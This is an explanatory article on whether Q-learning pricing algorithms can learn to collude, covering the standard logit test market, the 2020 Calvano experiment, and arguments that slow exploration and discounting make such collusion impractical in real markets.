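# How learning speed and noisy demand limit collusion by reinforcement-learning pricing algorithms

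## How learning algorithms set prices and what counts as collusion

A pricing algorithm is software that sets a firm's price. Some pricing algorithms apply a fixed rule, such as matching the cheapest rival. Others learn by trial and error. They try prices, record the profit from each, and come to favour the prices that earned most. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020) lists several companies that sell pricing software with a learning component, including a2i Systems for fuel and RepricerExpress for Amazon sellers. Economists and competition authorities worry that two learning algorithms, each working only for its own firm, could come to keep prices high as a cartel does, without the firms communicating.

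Most of the evidence on algorithmic collusion comes from simulations. Firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works, and it is hard to tell from a high price alone what caused it. In a simulation, the researcher knows the competitive price and can inspect everything the algorithm has learned.

### Two sellers and the temptation to undercut

Take two sellers with similar products, each of which costs 1 to make. In every period (one round of setting prices and observing the profits) both sellers post a price at the same moment. Customers then buy from one seller, from the other, or from neither. The usual way to describe such customers is a logit formula, in which market shares shift smoothly with prices, so that a slightly dearer seller loses some of its customers and keeps the rest. Seller 1's sales are

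q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / (exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and a is the quality of the products, set at 2 for both. The number μ, set at 0.25, measures how different customers think the products are. As μ approaches zero, a tiny price difference is enough to make all customers switch to the cheaper product. The final 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

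The competitive price, or Bertrand-Nash price, is the one at which neither seller would gain by changing its own price if the two competed only once. With these numbers, *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) calculates a competitive price of 1.4729, at which each seller earns 0.2229. This price is well above cost because the products are not perfect substitutes. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is 1.9250. At that price each seller earns 0.3375, 51 percent more than at the competitive price, although over a quarter of customers buy nothing.

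Each seller would like the other to charge 1.9250 while it charges less itself. The table gives one seller's profit in a single period for each of the four combinations of the two prices.

| | Rival charges 1.9250 | Rival charges 1.4729 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.9250 | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Seller charges 1.4729 | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

The lower price earns more whatever the rival charges. Against a rival at 1.9250, a seller free to pick any price would earn even more with a smaller cut, since the formula gives the highest profit, about 0.41, at a price near 1.66. If the sellers competed only once, they would therefore not keep to the monopoly price. Sellers who compete repeatedly have a reason not to cut prices, because a cut today may lead the rival to charge less tomorrow.

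Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran their experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) on this market. Most later work starts from that experiment, and the market has become the field's standard test. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) uses the same demand and cost figures for pricing agents built on large language models.

### How Q-learning arrives at a price

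The 2020 experiment used Q-learning, an algorithm that the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The algorithm starts with no information about the demand formula or how its rival chooses prices. It keeps a table with one cell for each combination of a state and a price. The state is the information the algorithm bases its price on, usually both firms' prices in the previous period. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that state and choosing prices well afterwards.

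A period runs as follows. The algorithm looks up the row for the current state and normally picks the price with the highest estimate. It observes its profit π and the new state s′ that the two prices have produced. Then it revises the one cell it has just used, for state s and price p:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (π + δ × highest Q in row s′)

All other cells stay the same. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the new experience. The discount factor δ is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's. The 2020 study set δ at 0.95, which makes a constant profit earned forever worth 20 times its one-period amount. On this basis, the monopoly profit is worth 6.75 and the competitive profit 4.46.

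Suppose that only the two prices in the table above are available and that α is 0.15. Both sellers charged the high price last period. In that row, the algorithm's estimate is 6.00 for the low price and 5.90 for the high price, so it cuts its price. The rival stays high, and the cut earns 0.3679, more than the 0.3375 from keeping the high price. But the algorithm is now in the state where it has just undercut its rival, and the best estimate in that row is only 4.46, because on earlier visits the rival answered with low prices. The new estimate for the low price is therefore 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.3679 + 0.95 × 4.46), or 5.79. This is below the 5.90 estimate for the high price, so the algorithm will keep the high price the next time both sellers have charged it.

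A program that always picked the price with the highest estimate would never find out more about prices it had dismissed early. Q-learning therefore explores, which means that with some probability it ignores the table and draws a price at random. In the 2020 study this probability is exp(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far and β sets how fast exploration fades. Every price is random at the start. With β at 4 × 10⁻⁶, the value the study focuses on most, about two in three prices are still random after 100,000 periods.

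Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy for a single decision-maker in a stable environment. No such guarantee exists for two algorithms that learn against each other, because each one's environment includes a rival whose behaviour keeps changing. Researchers have to run the algorithms to find out whether they settle into stable behaviour and what that behaviour is.

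### Profit gain and collusion

Researchers report the outcome of such runs as a profit gain, written Δ:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

The profit gain places the average profit per firm after learning has ended, π̄, on a scale from 0 at the competitive profit, πᴺ, to 1 at the monopoly profit, πᴹ. In the standard test market, an average profit of 0.32 gives a profit gain of about 0.85. Competitive pricing may not score exactly 0 when algorithms must choose from a short list of prices. If the list omits the competitive price of 1.4729, sellers who settle on the nearest price below it score −0.02, and sellers who settle on the nearest price above it score 0.12.

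Most of this literature uses the definition of collusion from economist Joseph Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019). Under this definition, firms collude when their strategies reward a rival for keeping to a supracompetitive price, meaning one above the competitive level, and punish it for departing from that price. Harrington compares the arrangement to a contract that no court enforces. The punishment must be large enough to make a price cut unprofitable, and carrying it out must be in the other firms' interest. A high profit gain is therefore not enough to establish collusion, since a government price floor could also raise prices above the competitive level without any such strategies.

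The standard test market shows how such a scheme deters price cuts. Suppose the rival responds to any cut by charging the competitive price forever. The best cut raises profit by about 0.07 for one period, then lowers it by 0.11 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.95, the later losses total almost thirty times the gain. Only a seller with a discount factor below about 0.4 would still cut its price.

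Den Boer and colleagues show that the profit gain does not measure whether sellers punish price cuts, using the example of two sellers who charge 1.9250 in every period whatever the other does. These sellers have a profit gain of 1, the maximum, but either could drop to 1.66 and earn 0.41 a period indefinitely without the other reacting. Prices stay high because both sellers are missing this opportunity, and a seller who noticed it would cut its price at once. Two sellers who draw every price at random from the list in the 2020 study earn 0.28 each on average, a profit gain of about one half, because most prices on that list are above the competitive one.

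Some theorists doubt that collusion should be defined by the presence of a threat. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a proof by Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and colleagues about a seller who draws prices from fixed probabilities and never reacts to anything. When this seller faces a well-behaved learning algorithm, the result can be high prices that neither side gains by abandoning. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues that this is not collusion because collusion requires two participants. *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’* (2026) likewise requires both sellers' choices to contribute to the outcome. Most work on Q-learning has kept Harrington's definition, which has the advantage that researchers can test for punishment.

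The law defines collusion in yet another way. American courts look for an agreement between firms, and almost always for communication behind it. Harrington concludes that firms do not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, if their pricing programs reach a reward-punishment scheme by themselves.

### The 2020 experiment

Earlier simulations had produced high prices without establishing what sustained them, so Calvano and colleagues examined the algorithms' strategies. They gave two Q-learning algorithms 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, and a memory of one period. Each algorithm therefore had 225 possible states and a table of 3,375 cells. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of 100 values of α and 100 values of β. A session counted as converged when neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods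 in a row.

Nearly all sessions converged, and the average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent across the range of α and β. At α = 0.15, the setting the study examines most closely, the average gain was 85 percent. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in just over a quarter of the sessions. In others they settled on two different prices, and in over a third they cycled among several. In about half the sessions, each algorithm's behaviour was the best reply to the other's, and on average the algorithms earned 0.2 percent less profit than the best reply would have earned.

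To see what kept prices high, the researchers waited until a pair of algorithms had converged, then forced one to cut its price for a single period to the level that would maximize its profit in that period. The other algorithm lowered its own price in the next period. Both prices then rose back to their earlier levels, in most cases within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the algorithm that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. When the forced cut was small, both prices fell below the level of that cut before recovering. Calvano and colleagues interpret this further drop as a sign of punishment, because prices that were simply drifting back to their earlier level would not fall further first.

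They also removed the conditions that collusion needs. Algorithms without memory cannot punish anything, and their profit gains were only slightly higher than the gaps in the price list would produce on their own. Making the algorithms short-sighted had a similar effect, with the profit gain falling to 16 percent at a discount factor of 0.35.

That result depends on how the algorithms explore. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of memoryless algorithm in a market with identical products. Those that explored at random ended at the lowest available price above cost. Those that started with inflated estimates, and tried new prices only as each estimate proved too high, ended far above cost. The paper calls the second outcome spurious collusion, because the algorithms had overlooked a profitable price cut and, without memory, could not punish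 one. Klein had the sellers set prices in turn instead of simultaneously. With few prices to choose from, his algorithms often reached high prices backed by punishment. With more prices, they tended towards cycles of gradual undercutting and sudden increases, with average prices still above the competitive level.

The price pattern after a forced cut does not necessarily prove a reward-punishment scheme, as Den Boer and colleagues show with a counterexample. Two sellers each choose between a high and a low price. If seller 1 cuts its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. Forcing seller 1 to cut therefore reproduces the published pattern, including the loss. But if seller 2 cuts, seller 1 keeps its price high, so seller 2 could undercut forever without being punished. When Den Boer and colleagues ran Q-learning with these two prices, both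 sellers ended up charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, but only about 43 percent of the sessions reached a pair of strategies that punished cuts and were best replies to each other.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, returned to the full list of 15 prices and trained 1,024 pairs. The pattern held up: the rival's price fell after a forced cut in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned in 98 percent. But in 960 pairs the rival also lowered its price after a forced increase. This alone would not rule out punishment, since a strategy may treat any departure from the usual price as a breach. Their calculation of incentives is stronger evidence against punishment. The one-period cut of the 2020 test lost money in 92 percent of pairs, as before, but the best possible deviation against each partner's fixed strategy, which the algorithms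 had never found, raised profit by 17.5 percent on average.

This is hard to reconcile with the average shortfall of 0.2 percent in the original study. Training differed somewhat (each pair had a fixed two million periods, with prices reset at random every 10,000), which may explain part of the difference. The high prices and the dip after a cut are well established in this market. It is less certain than the 2020 study suggested that the dip keeps prices high, and probably only some of the converged pairs meet the strict definition of collusion.

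A more practical question for competition policy, which Calvano and colleagues left open, is whether two algorithms could learn to sustain high prices in the time a real market allows and from the data it provides. Their algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of periods to converge, and Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that a period has to last long enough for customers to respond to a new price. In the main version of Calvano and colleagues' market, the two prices also determine sales exactly, whereas a real shop's sales vary for reasons unrelated to either price.

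## Why trial-and-error learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods

Calvano and colleagues counted their algorithms as having converged once no preferred price had changed for 100,000 periods. Passing this test took between about 400,000 and several million periods, depending on how slowly exploration faded. At the middle of the grid of parameter values (α = 0.125, β = 0.00001), it took 850,000 periods on average, or more than 2,300 years if each period is a day.

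The convergence test is strict because a change of preference in a single, rarely visited state restarts the count, even if the prices customers pay have long been steady. Calvano and colleagues note that their algorithms begin to raise prices long before they converge. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, used an even stricter test, requiring 100 million rounds without a change, because some of their algorithms had long memories and explored for a very long time. Convergence times from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

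### One cell per period

Q-learning updates one cell of its table per period, and in the standard test market the table has 3,375 cells. Each update gives the new experience a weight of only α. With α at 0.15, the arbitrary starting value still makes up 52 percent of a cell's estimate after four visits and about 4 percent after twenty. A larger α would replace the starting value sooner, but it would also shift most of the weight from earlier visits to the latest profit, which is harmful when that profit depends on a price the rival drew at random.

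Information about later profits also spreads slowly through the table. The estimate for a price cut includes the best estimate in the row for the state that follows the cut. If the rival starts to punish cuts, the lower profits first change the estimates in that row. The estimate for the cut itself changes only when the algorithm next makes the same cut from the same state.

The size of the table alone does not explain why learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods. If both sellers chose every price at random, each cell would receive 20 visits, on average, within 67,500 periods. But from those visits, a seller would estimate what each price earns against a rival who sets prices at random, and the estimates would be out of date once the rival began to follow a strategy.

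### A rival who is still exploring

The probability that a seller explores in period t is exp(−βt). With β at 0.00001, this is exp(−1), or 37 percent, after 100,000 periods. The probability that both sellers explore in the same period is then exp(−2), or 14 percent. At least one of the two prices is random in 60 percent of periods. The profit from a given price therefore keeps changing for reasons unrelated to the rival's strategy, and so does the price each seller prefers. Calvano and colleagues observe that their algorithms converge only when exploration has almost ended. By period 850,000, each seller draws a random price about once in 4,900 periods.

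The convergence time therefore depends largely on β, which the researchers chose. With β at 0.000004, the value they examine most closely, exploration takes 2.1 million periods to fall to the same level.

Exploration fades this slowly so that the algorithms visit every cell often enough to learn from it. Some cells belong to states that neither algorithm's preferred prices lead to. An algorithm visits such a cell by chance only if both sellers explored in the previous period and it explores again in the present one. In period t, this happens with probability exp(−3βt). Summed over a run with β at 0.000004, that gives about 83,000 periods, or about 25 visits to each of the 3,375 cells. Calvano and colleagues use a slightly more conservative formula and get about 20. At the fastest fading on their grid, with β at 0.00002, they get only 4, which they consider barely enough for decent learning.

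However, more exploration is not always better, because the random prices one algorithm tries in order to learn add noise to the other's results.

### When collusion becomes possible

Den Boer and colleagues demonstrated a more fundamental cause of delay by reducing the list of prices to two, the competitive price of 1.4729 and the monopoly price of 1.9250. With the profits already worked out for these prices, the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from cooperating by charging the high price, but each does better by "defecting" and charging the low one.

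With two prices and a memory of one period, there are four states. A strategy fixes a price for each state, so there are 16 possible strategies and 256 pairs of them, few enough to check one by one. Three prices would give 387 million pairs, and the fifteen prices in the 2020 experiment give a number of pairs with 530 digits. Den Boer and colleagues looked for equilibria, meaning pairs in which each strategy is the best reply to the other. They found at most three, and in each one both sellers use the same strategy.

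| Last period's prices (own, rival's) | Always Defect | Grim Trigger | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | Low | High | High |
| High, low | Low | Low | Low |
| Low, high | Low | Low | Low |
| Low, low | Low | Low | High |

Always Defect amounts to competitive pricing. Under the other two strategies, sellers punish a price cut. Under Grim Trigger, both charge the low price permanently after a single cut. Under Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, they charge it for one period and then return to the high price, much as the algorithms did after a forced cut in the 2020 experiment. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful algorithms in a simplified market learned Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.

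Whether these punishments deter a price cut depends on how often the rival explores. Suppose both sellers use Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, both charged the high price last period, and the rival never explores. A seller that cuts its price now earns 0.3679 instead of 0.3375, a gain of 0.030. In the next period both sellers charge the low price, and the seller that cut earns 0.2229 instead of 0.3375. With a discount factor of 0.95, this loss is worth 0.109, so the cut is unprofitable.

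A rival who explores picks one of the two prices at random. If it picks the low price, a seller who has also charged the low price earns 0.2229, while a seller who has stayed high earns only 0.1180. The average gain from charging the low price therefore rises with the rival's exploration. The expected loss also shrinks, because punishment depends less on what the seller did. Mismatched prices trigger punishment, so when the rival randomly picks the low price, a seller who kept its price high can be punished and a seller who cut can escape punishment.

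When the rival explores half the time, the average gain from a price cut is 0.049 and the expected loss is 0.011. The two are equal, at 0.041, when the rival explores 29.2 percent of the time. Above that rate, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is not an equilibrium. Grim Trigger, which punishes for longer, remains an equilibrium at exploration rates up to 51.5 percent.

Exploration takes thousands of periods to fall to these percentages. Den Boer and colleagues set β at 0.0001, 25 times the value in the main setting of the 2020 study, because two prices need less exploration than fifteen. Exploration then drops below 51.5 percent in period 6,633 and below 29.2 percent in period 12,308. Before period 6,633, Always Defect is the only equilibrium, so even two algorithms that learned perfectly would have no collusive equilibrium to learn.

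The calculation strictly holds only for a constant rate of exploration, but here the rate keeps falling, so Den Boer and colleagues checked it with 1,000 simulations, setting α to 0.15. After an initial dip, the share of pairs playing Always Defect grew steadily until about period 6,633. Grim Trigger then slowly began to appear, and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift remained negligible until period 12,308.

For the market with fifteen prices, they proved the weaker result that, for any discount factor, there is some rate of exploration above which no collusive equilibrium exists. For example, a rival whose prices are entirely random reacts to nothing, so a seller does best by charging 1.58 in every state. Nobody has calculated the critical rate for fifteen prices. If it were also 29.2 percent, the algorithms in the main setting of the 2020 study could not have begun to settle on a collusive equilibrium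 until about period 308,000.

### The coincidences that must follow

Once Win-Stay-Lose-Shift has become an equilibrium, the algorithms still have to learn it. By period 12,308, most pairs have learned Always Defect. To leave it, both algorithms must learn to charge the high price after a period in which both charged it. But algorithms that have learned to charge the low price in every state reach that state only when both explore in the same period and both happen to draw the high price. The chance is about 1 in 47 in period 12,308 and about 1 in 12,000 by period 40,000. Over the rest of the run after period 12,308, these chances add up to roughly 107 expected visits, half of them in the next 3,500 periods.

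Many of these visits make the sellers less likely to learn to keep the high price. A visit helps if the two sellers now charge the same price, either because both draw the high price again and raise their estimates for it, or because both charge the low price and earn less than they estimated. If the prices differ, the seller at the high price earns only 0.1180 and lowers its estimate for that price. The seller at the low price earns 0.3679 and raises its estimate for the low price.

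The two algorithms must also come to prefer the high price at about the same time. If one does so well before the other, it will charge the high price against a rival that stays low, earn 0.1180, and soon revert. Even after both have switched, a run of unlucky random prices can make one of them switch back, and the later this happens, the less exploration remains to repair it. In the simulations, 43 percent of individual sellers ended with Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and 41 percent of pairs had it on both sides, so sellers almost never reached it alone.

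Of the remaining pairs, 3.6 percent ended in Always Defect and 2.4 percent in Grim Trigger. Grim Trigger's low share is unsurprising, since one random low price ends the high prices it supports. The other 53 percent ended with strategies that were not best replies to each other. These results come from the 2022 working paper. Den Boer and colleagues still conclude in their article, published online by *Management Science* in June 2026, that the algorithms find collusive equilibria too late for the extra profit to matter to the firm.

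Chance can help as well as hinder cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied the same kind of two-action game and found that random fluctuations in learning, together with a low exploration rate and a small learning rate, help move a pair towards cooperation.

There is also a route that does without the chance meetings. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that algorithms can move from Always Defect to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift with little or no exploration, provided that their estimates start high enough. In terms of prices, the steps are these:

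1. Both sellers charge the low price, and their estimate for it sinks towards what it really earns. Eventually the high price, which they have not been trying, has the higher estimate.
2. They now charge the high price after a period of low prices, but return to the low price straight afterwards. Prices alternate, and the estimate for going back to the low price falls.
3. When that estimate drops below the one for staying at the high price, both sellers stay.

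Bertrand and colleagues avoid the problem of timing by assuming that both sellers use one shared table, so they always switch together. The starting values also matter. In the two-price market with a discount factor of 0.95, the estimate for staying at the high price would have to start between 5.57 and 6.75. Den Boer and colleagues started it at 4.56, the value of the high price against a rival who sets prices at random.

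A pair can also get stuck alternating between high and low prices indefinitely. Kasberger and colleagues found that some of their algorithms ended up charging the equivalent of the high price only after both sellers had charged the low one, and two sellers that follow this rule produce that cycle.

People learn to cooperate in this kind of game much faster than the algorithms do. In Kasberger and colleagues' laboratory sessions, participants played at most 15 games, and a game with a discount factor of 0.95 lasts 20 rounds on average. Even after training to convergence, algorithms with the standard learning and exploration settings cooperated less than people did in each of the twelve versions of the game. People have some advantage in this comparison because they start with a lifetime's experience of cooperation and can guess at an opponent's intentions. Still, the comparison suggests that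 the slowness comes more from Q-learning than from the game, and later methods have reduced it.

### The cost of exploring less

An obvious remedy is to let exploration fade faster, which Den Boer and colleagues tried in the two-price market with 1,000 pairs for each value of β. The third column of the table below gives the expected number of periods in which both sellers draw the high price by chance after Win-Stay-Lose-Shift has become an equilibrium.

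| β | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift possible from period | Chance meetings at the high price after that | Share of pairs ending in Win-Stay-Lose-Shift or Grim Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,000 | 10,700 | 0.55 |
| 0.00001 | 123,000 | 1,070 | 0.54 |
| 0.0001 | 12,300 | 107 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 1,230 | 11 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 123 | 1 | 0.01 |

Some of the slowness is unnecessary. Raising β from 0.000001 to 0.00001 makes the process ten times as fast without measurably reducing collusion, and the next tenfold increase reduces it fairly little. Beyond that, collusion collapses. With β at 0.01, the algorithms could begin to collude in period 123, but on average they both set the high price by chance only once, which gives them a single opportunity to learn that they can collude.

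The collapse occurs because the algorithms have too little time in which the rival explores rarely enough for collusion to be profitable, yet often enough for both sellers to charge the high price at the same time. It has little to do with filling the table, which has only eight cells in this market. With β at 0.001, each cell has received about 150 visits on average by the time Win-Stay-Lose-Shift becomes an equilibrium, yet only 16 percent of pairs end up colluding.

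Other adjustments did no better. When den Boer and colleagues started exploration at 29.2 percent, so that Win-Stay-Lose-Shift was possible from the first period, learning was still slow and the share of pairs that reached it fell from 41 to about 36 percent. A real firm could not choose this starting rate, because it depends on profits that the firm does not yet know. A constant exploration rate of 10 percent also reduced collusion. Changing the learning rate did not help much either. The share of pairs in Win-Stay-Lose-Shift was highest, at 50 percent, with α at 0.10, compared with 28 percent at 0.05 and 34 percent at 0.25.

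Den Boer and colleagues conclude that this form of Q-learning is inherently slow. Their evidence supports this only for the adjustments they tried, in a market with two prices. A better exploration schedule, or starting values like those Bertrand and colleagues use, might still speed up learning.

Longer exploration can increase or reduce collusion, depending on the payoffs. Kasberger and colleagues raised the expected number of exploratory visits per cell from 20 to 1,000 in a game where mutual defection pays 25, a lone defector gets 50 and a lone cooperator gets 12. With a discount factor of 0.95, this raised the algorithms' cooperation rate by about 30 percentage points when mutual cooperation paid 40 or 48, but lowered it by 30 points when mutual cooperation paid only 32. At 32, the gain from defecting is large relative to the benefit of cooperating, and longer exploration gives the algorithms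 more opportunity to learn that. In the two-price market, this relative gain is between its values in the games that pay 40 and 48, which fits the finding that collusion increases there when exploration fades more slowly.

### High prices from too little exploration

Cutting exploration short prevents most pairs from learning to collude, but it does not necessarily lower prices. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) studied a few Q-learning algorithms that buy and sell stored electricity, using only past market prices and their own profits. The algorithms quickly reached outcomes that looked like collusion, which Abada and Lambin attribute to imperfect exploration rather than to the algorithms' sophistication.

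The two-price market shows how this can happen. Suppose two algorithms without memory have both drifted to the high price. Each keeps just one estimate for each price, so it cannot punish a rival's price cut. The estimate for the high price is 6.75, the value of earning 0.3375 forever. The estimate for the low price is 4.46, left over from a time when both sellers charged it. A cut would now earn 0.3679, and the seller could repeat it every period because the rival cannot react. But with α at 0.15, a single random try raises the estimate for the low price only to 4.81. The seller needs 27 such tries, all against a rival at the high price, before that estimate exceeds the one for the high price. If exploration ends sooner, both sellers keep the high price for good, although neither would be punished for cutting it.

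*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) analyses a simplified model of this kind. If exploration continues forever at a constant rate, the algorithms do not settle on cooperation. If it fades too fast, they may never learn to compete. The paper also simulates a market in which firms choose quantities instead of prices and remember one period, with exploration rates that end at 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. The algorithms that explored more cooperated less.

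This appears to contradict den Boer and colleagues, who found less collusion with less exploration, because the two groups measured different things. Den Boer and colleagues counted pairs whose strategies punish price cuts and are best replies to each other, while Abada and colleagues counted cooperative choices, whatever the reason for them. A pair that stops exploring early can make many cooperative choices without meeting den Boer and colleagues' criteria.

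In their 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues also found that the algorithms often failed to reach an equilibrium at the end of the grid where exploration fades fastest and chance exploration brings as few as four visits per cell. The average profit gain was still at least 70 percent everywhere on the grid. In defence of the collusive reading, they calculate that even at that end the algorithms earned, on average, at most 1.2 percent less than they would have with the best reply. If that is right, the mistakes were too small to explain the high prices, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later found much larger missed gains, which casts some doubt on this defence.

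The amount of exploration needed to avoid the trap depends on how much the algorithm has to learn. The memoryless algorithms that learned to price competitively in the 2023 article by Calvano and colleagues had only 15 cells to fill, and they succeeded even though their random exploration faded a hundred times as fast as in the main setting of the 2020 experiment. An algorithm that remembers last period's prices has 225 times as many cells. A firm that ended its exploration early to save money could be left with high prices that no punishment supports, long before its software could learn to collude.

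## What the learning time means in years and in lost profit

The time needed for 850,000 periods of learning in a real market depends on the length of a period, which the firm cannot shorten at will because customers need time to respond to each new price. A seller of ten units a day could change its price every second, but it would earn nothing in nearly all of those seconds, whatever it charged.

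The table converts 850,000 periods into calendar time. It does the same for 50,000 periods, the time Frick reports for a more advanced algorithm.

| One price every | 850,000 periods | 50,000 periods | Where such a period is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,327 years | 137 years | Shops that reprice overnight |
| Hour | 97 years | 5.7 years | German petrol stations |
| Two minutes | 3.2 years | 69 days | Amazon sellers, at most |
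| Minute | 1.6 years | 35 days | Online advertising auctions |
| Second | 10 days | 14 hours | Electronic financial markets |

German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour on average, and Frick notes that margins there rose within a couple of years of firms adopting pricing software, far sooner than the 97 years in the table. The Amazon row comes from Hettich's *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* (2021), which uses the site's limit of 30 price updates an hour. Buyers of most products respond more slowly than sellers can update prices, so an Amazon seller could expect learning to take at least 3.2 years.

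For ordinary goods, then, Q-learning from scratch takes years at best. The experimental study *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) calls such learning impractical in actual markets. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) adds that demand is unlikely to stay stable for long, so a pricing algorithm in a real market may have to keep exploring, and might then never settle as the 2020 algorithms did.

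### How far ahead the firm looks

A long wait matters less to a firm that cares about the distant future. The discount factor in the 2020 experiment was 0.95. For a given discount factor, Den Boer and colleagues calculated the effective time horizon, which they define as the number of periods after which later profits together contribute less than 0.1 percent of the total.

Their formula follows from the lowest and highest profits a seller can earn in one period. In the standard test market the lowest, π_min, is 0.0911, which a seller earns by charging 1.97 against a rival at 1.43. The highest, π_max, is 0.4270, from the best reply to a rival at 1.97. All profits after period T are together worth at most

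π_max × (δᵀ⁺¹ + δᵀ⁺² + …) = π_max × δᵀ⁺¹ / (1 − δ)

All profits from the first period onwards are worth at least π_min × δ / (1 − δ). Dividing the first amount by the second gives δᵀ × π_max / π_min, the largest share of the total that could possibly come after period T. Setting this share to 0.001 and solving for T gives

T = log(π_min / (1000 × π_max)) / log(δ)

For δ = 0.95 this is −8.45 / −0.0513, or 165 periods after rounding up. The formula allows for the worst case, in which profits are as low as possible early and as high as possible later. If profit is constant, 0.02 percent of its discounted value comes after period 165, and half comes in the first 14 periods.

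The quickest algorithms in the 2020 experiment needed about 400,000 periods to converge. At a discount factor of 0.95, the weight on a profit in period 400,000 is one divided by a number with more than 8,900 digits. Den Boer and colleagues therefore object to calling the profit gain a "sizable extra-profit". For a firm maximizing discounted profit, anything the algorithm earns after convergence is worth practically nothing, and learning would have to become more than 2,400 times as fast to change that.

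### Patience and the discount factor

A discount factor of 0.95 is too low if a period is an hour, because no business is that impatient. A firm with this discount factor values a profit at the same time tomorrow at 29 percent of a profit now, and a profit a year from now at about 10⁻¹⁹⁵ of it. Frick makes the same point about a discount factor of 0.99 per half-hour, which works out at around 10⁻⁷⁷ per year.

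Den Boer and colleagues suggest 0.9999 as a realistic discount factor for a firm that sets prices daily and faces an interest rate of 3.7 percent a year. This gives an effective time horizon of 84,516 periods, or about 231 years. Measured in years, the horizon depends on the interest rate and hardly at all on how often the firm changes its price, because a shorter period calls for a discount factor closer to 1. A firm that sets prices hourly at the same interest rate needs a discount factor of about 0.999996, and its horizon is still over 230 years.

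This considerably weakens the argument from the 165 periods. If the algorithm sets one price an hour, learning takes 97 years, and at a discount rate of 3.7 percent a year only 3 percent of the value of a constant stream of profit comes after that. If it sets one price a minute, learning takes 1.6 years, and 94 percent of the value is still to come. A patient firm in a fast enough market would have good reason to wait for collusive profits, if its algorithm could still learn to collude at the discount factor this rate implies.

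Den Boer and colleagues reran the 2020 experiment with discount factors approaching 1, and the profit gain fell. With the original list of prices, the gain stayed between 70 and 90 percent, but with a list centred on the competitive price it dropped much further. In the two-price market, where they could identify the strategies, the share of pairs of algorithms that ended in a collusive equilibrium went to zero.

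They offer a possible explanation, which the two-price market illustrates. If both sellers charge the high price forever, the profit is worth 6.75 to each at a discount factor of 0.95 and 3,375 at 0.9999. The algorithm's estimate for the high price starts at 4.56 in the first case and at about 2,278 in the second. If both sellers now prefer the high price and keep charging it, each update closes a fraction α(1 − δ) of the remaining gap. With α at 0.15, closing half the gap takes 92 updates at 0.95 and about 46,000 at 0.9999, by which time exploration may have faded too far for the algorithm to correct its other estimates. Scaling all profits down by 1 − δ would keep the numbers small but leave this fraction unchanged, and den Boer and colleagues found that it did not help.

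More exploration did not help either. When β was lowered from 0.0001 to 0.00001, collusive equilibria still disappeared as the discount factor approached 1, and convergence took longer. A higher discount factor lengthens the horizon but reduces collusion, while slower-fading exploration delays the start of any collusion. Den Boer and colleagues accept that some combination of the two settings might pay off in time, but they think that if a firm had to search for it, its software could no longer be said to collude autonomously. That is partly a matter of definition, since firms tune their software anyway. In practice, the search is difficult because the right settings depend on demand, which the firm does not know at the start.

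### What the firm earns while the algorithm learns

At a discount factor of 0.95, practically every price within the effective time horizon is random. Even with the fastest-fading exploration in the 2020 grid, a seller sets a non-random price less than once in 165 periods on average. Over a whole run in the study's main setting, it draws about 250,000 random prices, equal to 28 years of hourly pricing.

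The profit from random prices depends on the list they come from. On the 2020 list, which lies mostly above the competitive price, it is about a quarter more than the competitive profit. Den Boer and colleagues also tested a list of fifteen prices from 1.06 to 1.89, centred on the competitive price. On that list, random pricing earned 0.1723, over 22 percent less than the competitive profit. It earned less even though the average price equalled the competitive price, because a seller sells most when its price is close to cost, where it earns almost nothing on each unit.

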